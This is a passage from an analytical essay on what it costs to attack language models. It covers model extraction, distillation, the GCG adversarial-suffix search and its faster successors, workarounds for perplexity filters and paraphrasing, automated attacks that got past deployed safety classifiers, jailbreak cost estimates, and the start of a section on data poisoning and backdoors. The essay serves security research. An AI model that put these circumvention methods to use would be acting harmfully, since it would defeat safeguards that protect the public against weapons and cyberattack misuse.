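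Making an attack 100 times more expensive adds less than seven bits of security, and how much that helps depends on the starting cost. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 queries and each puzzle takes 100 seconds. The puzzles would take about 1,400 hours of processor time, which costs about $70 at 5 cents an hour. That might stop a student, but not a company that wants a competitor's model. The attacker can also try to get easier puzzles by sending inputs that resemble an ordinary customer's. The main problem with e-mail postage is that it burdens every sender equally, and calibration avoids this only as long as attackers and customers send different queries.

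### Extracting part of a language model

An unexpected shortcut can make extracting a model much cheaper than retraining a copy. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 on queries to recover the exact final layer, up to a mathematical symmetry, of two OpenAI language models, Ada and Babbage.

A language model's final layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a large matrix W to produce one logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Each list of logits therefore depends on only h numbers, so if an attacker collects more than h lists, the extra ones are combinations of those already collected. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then gives h and recovers W apart from an unknown h × h transformation. The value of h, which indicates the model's size, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

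OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only a few top tokens, not the full list of logits, but it also let customers raise the logit of any token they chose. Each feature was harmless by itself, but together they let the attacker reconstruct the whole list by raising different tokens into the top few and subtracting the known increase.

The researchers also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One suggested change, forbidding customers from using both features in the same query, raises the cost of the attack but doesn't rule out slower versions. The final layer is only a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy. But customers had been able to get information OpenAI kept secret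 by paying the normal price for queries, and $20 worth of queries would have been too few to trigger a limit aimed at large-scale copying.

### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation, without needing its parameters. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca this way on 52,000 examples, which cost less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. A group at Berkeley soon found that such inexpensive copies picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge or reasoning.

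Larger purchases may achieve more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. It does suggest how much querying a provider's limits have to withstand.

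The copying campaign averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily reach that number, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also have stopped honest users. If each exchange cost 2 cents, the whole campaign would have cost about $320,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. Raising the price tenfold would bring the total to $3.2 million, but every other customer would have to pay the higher price too. A stricter identity check that added $100 to the cost of each fraudulent account would add $2.4 million, and most honest customers would have to pass it only once.

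## Is searching for adversarial text too expensive?

An attacker who has a private copy of a language model can query it without accounts or limits, but still has to find text that makes it misbehave. In 2023 this search took so much computation that some researchers proposed counting it as part of the defence. Attackers have since reduced the computation needed, partly by improving the original algorithm and partly by switching to other kinds of search.

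### Why text is harder to search than an image

An attacker can raise a pixel value by one level, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change fairly well. A token can only be swapped for another token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient predicts the effect of tiny adjustments to those numbers, which almost never produce another real token. Swapping tokens often changes the embedding too much for the gradient to predict the effect well. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens allows about 10^96 strings of 20 tokens.

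GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, combines the gradient with trial and error. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to find a suffix s that, when added to a forbidden request x, minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s).

Here y is the opening of a compliant answer, and p is the probability that the model produces it. A model that has started to comply usually continues.

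At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens, which gives 5,120 possible changes. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It needs 500 such steps, or 256,000 model evaluations, because the gradient is a poor guide to which replacements work. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of the replacements with their actual effects and found an agreement of only 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

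Small differences between search algorithms greatly affect how often they succeed. Unlike GCG, the older method AutoPrompt chooses one position in the suffix before each step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot with weak safety training, produce exact harmful sentences. AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. Two methods that relied on the gradient alone never succeeded.

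Much of GCG's computation does not have to be repeated for each new request. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests, and it worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with stronger safety training. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some commercial ones. By trying several suffixes, the researchers got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87% of requests and GPT-4 with 47%, but Claude 2 with only 2%.

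### The 2023 case for limiting attackers' computation

Neel Jain and colleagues argued in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that text attacks need a different threat model from image attacks. Limiting how much an attacker may change an image makes sense if a person might look at it, but nobody checks a chatbot's prompts for subtle changes. They proposed limiting the number of model evaluations instead. GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, so they thought a defence that greatly increased that computation would be valuable against realistic attackers.

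Their own tests allowed 500 steps on each of two models, with 512 candidates and one gradient per step, for a total of 513,000 evaluations. They also gave less weight to white-box attacks, because commercial developers keep their models' parameters secret, and someone who has an open model's parameters can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it, without searching for adversarial text.

An attack can cost a million times more than another and still be cheap. In Li and colleagues' tests, a full GCG run against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 49 minutes. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.60. At that price, thousands of attacks would be a serious expense for a researcher, but someone who wants one dangerous answer could afford it.

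### Filters and paraphrases

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable text. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a passage of n tokens:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any harmful request in the test set before the attacker added a suffix. A stricter version checked the prompt ten tokens at a time, so a long ordinary request could not hide a short stretch of gibberish. Across five models, the two versions caught nearly every GCG suffix.

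Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack to the filter by minimising a weighted sum,

(1 − α) · L(s) + α · log(perplexity).

GCG struggled to find suffixes that both succeeded as attacks and passed the filters. With α at 0.1, almost every suffix passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one, and raising α further made the attack useless. Shortening the suffixes to ten tokens helped. They worked 52% of the time on average, and 32% passed the stricter filter. The filters flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, too many for a commercial service to reject outright.

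Paraphrasing worked even better against the unadapted attack. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt before it reached the target model, which usually removed the suffix. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On another open chatbot, Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% of harmful requests that Guanaco answered without an attack. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%.

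A white-box attacker can get around the paraphraser with two searches. The first finds a suffix that works on the chatbot, and the second finds text that the paraphraser will turn into that suffix. Jain and colleagues tried the second search with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, and it reproduced all ten tokens of the suffix. If the second search takes as long as the first, paraphrasing only doubles the attacker's computation, which adds one bit of security. They expected the attack to be much harder against a paraphraser whose parameters are secret.

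In the same paper, splitting words into unusual fragments reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. The one adapted attack it reports, which built the suffix from single characters, did worse than the original.

Attacks that need a lot of compute are a problem for defenders too, because adversarial training requires a steady supply of new ones. Running GCG for every training example would have taken far too long, so Jain and colleagues trained a model on attacks written by people instead. The model still complied with 95% of requests that carried a GCG suffix, compared with 96% before the training.

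They cautioned that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They also mentioned DiffPure, an image defence that nobody had broken, perhaps "only" because attacking it took too much computation. Attacks with exact gradients have since weakened it.

### Faster versions of GCG

GCG spends most of its time testing candidates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a much smaller model, GPT-2, to screen them first. At each step, both models score a small sample of the candidates. The more closely their rankings agree, the fewer of the remaining candidates the large model has to test. On Llama 2, simulated annealing, an old optimisation technique, reduced the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.7 on its own. Adding the screening reduced it to 1.6, so 500 steps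 take 13 minutes instead of 77.

*Faster-GCG* chooses candidates more carefully. It favours replacement tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, because the gradient is more reliable there, and it never tests the same suffix twice. With 64 candidates per step instead of 512, it matched the success rate of the full GCG run in 32,000 evaluations and seven minutes. But plain GCG with 64 candidates also took seven minutes, and its success rate was only about seven percentage points lower. Most of the saving was therefore available by running the original algorithm with fewer candidates.

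*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant of GCG that changes several tokens per step. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods under the same conditions, the variant raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 58% to 90% but did worse than GCG on the four other models. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient computation with a prediction. The attacker still has to test the candidates, so this can save much time only if there are few of them.

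### Other kinds of search

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) adapts PGD, the standard image attack, to text. The attack begins with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, so PGD can adjust the weights gradually, as it does with pixel values. After each step, the attack pushes the mixture towards fewer tokens, then takes the token with the largest weight at each position and tests the resulting text. In one example, the attack narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to ten.

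This attack was up to ten times faster than GCG, although that figure depends on running 25 attacks in parallel. With one minute per prompt on Vicuna, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 83% for GCG. GCG completed only about 18 steps in that minute, or some 4,600 evaluations, which is less than 2% of its usual 256,000. The usual number of evaluations therefore greatly overstated the computation needed to attack a weakly protected model, even before the faster attack.

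An attack can also work without gradients. BEAST, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), builds the suffix one token at a time. At each step, it extends each of the k best partial suffixes with k different next tokens that are likely under the model, then keeps the best k of the k² results. In one minute on a single GPU, it succeeded 89% of the time against Vicuna but only 9% of the time against Llama 2.

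Random search did much better on well-protected models. Maksym Andriushchenko and Francesco Croce, who had designed Square Attack for images, developed a similar method for text with Nicolas Flammarion. It starts with a prompt template written by a person, adds a suffix, and keeps random changes that make a compliant answer more likely. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested it on ten models in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Its average success rate was 89%, compared with 28% for GCG, and it needed less computation. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Part of the saving comes from the work a person did to write the template, which others can reuse for free.

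The table compares each method with GCG in the same test.

| Change to the search | Model | Result compared with GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model screens candidates, with annealing | Llama 2 | 5.6 times faster, 74% success instead of 69% |
| Small model screens candidates, in Li and colleagues' retest | Llama 2 | 4 times faster, 57% instead of 66% |
| GCG with 64 candidates per step | Llama 2 | 7 times faster, 58% instead of 66% |
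| Faster-GCG with 64 candidates per step | Llama 2 | 7 times faster, 66% for both |
| PGD on mixtures of tokens | Vicuna | 87% instead of 83% after one minute |
| Random search from a written template | Average of ten models | 89% instead of 28%, with less computation |

Comparing success rates across studies is risky. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of five answers contained no standard refusal phrase, and reported an 82% success rate for BEAST on a larger version of Vicuna. Boreiko and colleagues gave the same attack more computation but measured only 32%. They added safety instructions to the model's prompt and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful.

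### What happened to the 2023 defences

The simple perplexity filter was the first to fail. BEAST builds its suffixes from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so they have lower perplexity than GCG's. Against a filter with the same kind of threshold as Jain and colleagues', BEAST succeeded on Vicuna 70% of the time after one minute of computation, which costs about 3 cents at $2 an hour.

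Boreiko and colleagues got past the windowed filter by having random search reject any change that the filter would catch. On Llama 2, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised the median computation from 3.4 × 10^16 to 2.3 × 10^17 operations, which adds less than three bits of security. On a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second, the time rises from about six minutes to 39, and the cost from 19 cents to $1.30.

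They argue that such a filter creates a false sense of robustness, because it doesn't stop attacks but makes them take too much computation for researchers to test thoroughly. Their alternative scores each token by how often it follows the previous one in a large collection of text, which takes almost no computation. Random search reached the same 62% against this filter with only 1.5 times its usual computation.

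A perplexity filter can still give real protection, at least against random search, if the provider can tolerate more false alarms. Boreiko and colleagues set their thresholds to let through 99.9% of ordinary prompts, while Jain and colleagues' windowed filter had let through about 91%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter to let through 95%, random search struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2.

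The evidence against paraphrasing as a defense is weaker. The two-stage attack from 2023 shows that a white-box attacker can defeat it, but not how much effort this takes when the paraphraser is secret. The most successful recent attacks use text such as persuasive stories and false claims of authority, which would probably survive paraphrasing better than a GCG suffix because a good paraphrase keeps a prompt's meaning.

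### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the results of their attacks on 12 defences. They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly generate text, score the result and use the best attempts to improve the next ones.

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a text, saw the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five attempts per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each example and updated the attacking model's parameters to favour what had worked.
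- In the search attack, another language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. For the detectors, the target model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

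| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
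| Hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, and an undefended model scores about the same. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without being designed for it, and 95% of the time once the attacking model had a full description of the defense.

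PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% with no defence to 39%.

The target model also mattered. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat this model too, but did not test this. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker would probably have to start several independent searches, not just run one for longer.

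Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, but they still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work with whole words and sentences. So Jain and colleagues were largely right that searching for text with gradients is difficult. Their estimate of the compute required became outdated mainly because attackers found other ways to search. AI agents have also begun to design new optimisers.

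A language model can propose a complete, plausible sentence and use the target's reply to improve it, so it needs far fewer attempts than a method that changes one token at a time. When the search attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries. With the defences the researchers tested, the median was between 14 and 46, an increase of at most a factor of 3.5, or less than two bits. Each query costs more than one of GCG's evaluations because it uses a large commercial model as well as the model that writes the attempt. But if a query costs 10 cents, 46 of them cost $4.60.

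As a group, the human contestants were more successful than the search attack. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The contest is a poor guide to the cost of labour, though, because hundreds of people worked on it for a chance at a prize and most presumably earned nothing.

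### Should a test limit the attacker's budget?

Jain and colleagues wanted to limit attackers to a realistic budget, while Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computation. In the latter group's view, a defence is not secure in the way a cipher is if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

Suppose the cluster has 1,000 processors, each performing 10^14 operations a second. Renting it for a day at $2 per processor-hour would cost $48,000 and provide about 2^73 operations, enough to repeat the median attack on Llama 2's windowed perplexity filter about 37,000 times. Even if the cluster could test one AES-128 key with every operation, it would need about 10^14 years to try all 2^128 keys.

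The objection to testing with unlimited computation is that few real attackers have a cluster or a reason to spend $48,000, so a defence that fails the test might still stop nearly everyone who would attack it. Jain and colleagues made a similar point about white-box tests, which they thought had led researchers to dismiss defences with practical value.

The objection is weaker where researchers have measured the cost. The search attack was allowed 800 queries but usually needed fewer than 100 when it succeeded, a number many individuals could afford. A fixed budget can also make a defence look more secure than it is, because optimisers improve. By Li and colleagues' measurements, 32,000 evaluations now achieve what once took 256,000, so an attacker with the 2023 budget can do about eight times as much. A defence that withstood 513,000 evaluations of GCG might therefore fail against the same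 number from a better optimiser.

Knowledge of the defence may matter more than the budget. In the contest, about one in nine submissions (11.1%) succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, but only one in 250 (0.4%) succeeded when MELON was defending it. Contestants did not know which defence they faced, if any. The search attack had a description of MELON, and adding MELON to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the attack's median only from 13 queries to 20.

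## What does it cost to get past deployed AI safeguards?

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated were research designs. Companies that sell access to the most capable models protect them more heavily, at least on a few subjects such as biological weapons. They train the model to refuse, but people have routinely found prompts that get around this training. So the companies also run classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and cut it off if it turns to a forbidden subject.

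### 3,700 hours of red-teaming

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that followed a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

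Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, a test known as red-teaming. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 chats, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. Four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, but only one did so with a universal jailbreak.

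At $50 an hour, 3,700 hours of labour would cost $185,000. That is a reasonable guess at the cost of finding another universal jailbreak by rerunning the same contest, but it isn't a lower bound on the cost of finding one by other methods. People who know the same tricks tend to fail in the same ways, so the thousandth hour of failure rules out less than the first. Sending queries automatically also avoids the need for hourly labour.

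### An automated attack

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran such a program against two companies' classifiers, and it announced the results in February 2026. The only feedback the program received was whether a classifier had flagged each query. Davies and colleagues then scored the models' non-empty answers to new questions about biological misuse by how many of the expected technical details each contained.

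| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score after the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up prompting | 75.6% |

The attack on Anthropic's classifiers used only about twice as many queries as there were chats in the contest, and each query cost a twentieth of a cent. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier successful fully automated attack on these classifiers. Anthropic said the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

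However, the $330 covers only the queries. The researchers spent months developing the method, and they used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own training. If three people worked on it for four months at $15,000 a month each, development would have cost $180,000, about as much as the contest's labour.

Davies and colleagues also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Their attack raises many flags, which they expect would get ordinary accounts banned. If half of the 660,000 queries raise a flag and the provider bans an account after ten flags, the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, these cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. If an identity check raises the price of an account to $100, the total is $3.3 million. That many accounts is plausible, given that Anthropic alleged a copying campaign used 24,000.

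Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that providers look for patterns across many queries instead of judging each conversation separately. An attack that raised fewer flags would weaken this protection, as with the detectors that store an image classifier's recent queries.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has also improved the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attackers had got past the original pair by having the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. The new system reads the prompt and the answer together. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, first checks every conversation using almost no compute. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

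In a trial on real traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. The table shows how the original design and three successors performed in red-teaming. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Red-teaming queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (original = 100) |
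| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 28 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 |

Red-teamers worked for about 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. The system is probably stronger than the original, but a single weakness is limited evidence. At the original system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

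The result for the third system also depended on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The February attack still worked after Anthropic updated its classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran it at Anthropic and scored the results with the company's latest deployed classifier. On three Claude models, 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got through.

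### What a jailbroken model can still do

A successful jailbreak can still produce poor answers, because the model has to decode a cipher or play a role while it works on the question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It lowers V, the value of a success, in the condition for a profitable attack.

Jailbreaks used to make models much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on newer models, using harmless science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible, and it still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model tested without a jailbreak, on every benchmark.

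Attacks can get past the classifiers without making the model's answers much worse. Some elaborate ciphers got past them at least half the time but reduced the model's capability by about a third, while the February attack reduced it by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on this loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

The tax may still matter for long tasks. In a preliminary test, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task by an average of 40%. Small losses compounding over many steps could explain this, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. For example, if a jailbreak lowers the chance of completing each step from 99% to 95%, the chance of completing ten in a row falls from about 90% to 60%.

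### FAR.AI's prices

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations plus 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

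| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations worked against Grok 77% of the time, compared with 6% for the random ones. Skill therefore reduced the cost of an attack far more than a modest drop in query prices would have.

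The averages are FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so an appendix to the report estimates the cost of finding the first. It assumes that the attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the survivors on up to 103 requests in all, enough to tell fairly reliably whether a combination really clears the 75% bar. The estimate is

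cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n/W) × r,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that survive the first test, n is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of combinations survive the first test. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or about 88 cents. If one in 50 combinations passes both tests, the attacker spends about $44. If r is 3, the estimate rises to $131.

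The correction r raises the estimate when the successful combinations are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is more exposed than a model with ten versions of one weakness. That is a good reason to call the first model less secure, but a random search through the same list would, on average, reach its first success equally soon with either model, so r probably makes the estimate too high for that search.

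By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak. The estimates depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, while the estimator gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the first test. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the fixed cost of building it.

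### When a search finds nothing

FAR.AI gives a minimum of $14,200 where it found no universal jailbreak. The calculation uses a statistical rule of thumb known as the rule of three. If a fraction p of all combinations works, the chance that n random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If 0.3% of combinations worked, 1,000 random tests would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of combinations work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one combination gives the attacker's minimum average cost. FAR.AI reports the same minimum, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't show which of them is hardest to jailbreak.

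The biology results may also undercount universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and people who checked a sample found that it had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of successes evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't be that even, because the same judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier version of Grok, but it may have missed some for Grok and Gemini. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because people who checked 200 attempts on earlier versions of those models found no successes.

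The $14,200 figure applies only to random search through one list of combinations, which is its main limitation. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, such as GCG and the February attack, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. As with DiffPure, that expense is a bigger obstacle to testers than to attackers. The February attack used $330 of queries, about a fortieth of FAR.AI's minimum, although it targeted an older Claude model and the $330 excludes the cost of developing the method. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not run the hardest possible test.

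FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had already developed a universal one for cyberattack requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the institute's jailbreak, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

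Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the ones the Institute reported. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

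Even so, experts need longer to get past safeguards than they used to. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time the Institute took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though it could still get past every system it tested. The improvement is concentrated in a few subjects. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

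The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is again mostly a count of hours spent without success. XOOMAR reports Anthropic's statement that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. A researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken the model. According to Kovacs, Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the researcher's examples came from other models and the rest contained only publicly available information.

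### Stopping less skilled attackers

Developers can reply that a team of government researchers is the wrong test of their safeguards. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who have less time, can afford fewer queries and would struggle to build such an attack. By that standard, the months spent developing the attack are evidence that the safeguards work.

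Developing the attack is a fixed cost, because it produces a piece of text that users can put in front of many different forbidden questions. If development cost $180,000 and 1,000 people used the text, the cost would be $180 per person. Bans would do little to stop these users, because nearly all the flags come from searching for the text rather than using it.

So far, secrecy has kept the cost high for everyone else. The Institute withheld its code, the texts it found, and important details of the method. After watching experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, it concluded that doing so would take substantial further research.

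If one of the texts leaked, the provider could block it. But Zhu and colleagues got 135 texts from a single $330 run of the attack, or about $2.40 per text. Someone with the software could therefore replace blocked texts at little cost until the provider improved the classifiers enough to stop the method.

Less skilled attackers can also choose another model. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request outside biology, they may get help from Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's software could jailbreak for about $58. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers block them, but their own adaptations of public techniques often succeeded. Fable 5's safeguards therefore add the most protection where it can do something harmful that less protected models can't.

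How long a leaked jailbreak stays useful depends on how quickly the provider responds. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that developers set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on reports. A researcher described several jailbreaks for Anthropic's chatbots in July 2026. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* reported the researcher's claims that one still worked and that the company had not replied to e-mails about it.

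In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system would grade them by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A jailbreak that took months to develop could still be rated severe for ease of deployment if anyone can now paste it into a chat.

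## How much data or training does it take to change a model's behaviour?

A jailbreak changes only a model's input. An attacker can also change the model itself, either by planting material in a developer's training data or by retraining a copy whose parameters are public. Developers have relied on both attacks being too demanding to carry out. Planting enough material seemed impractical because training datasets are enormous, and some open models have safeguards meant to make harmful retraining slow and expensive.

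### A percentage of the data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they can miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to measure the attacker's resources as a percentage of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in a 2024 study of language models. If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, the attacker has to supply more tokens as the dataset grows. Larger models usually train on more data, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have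 to plant 260 million tokens.

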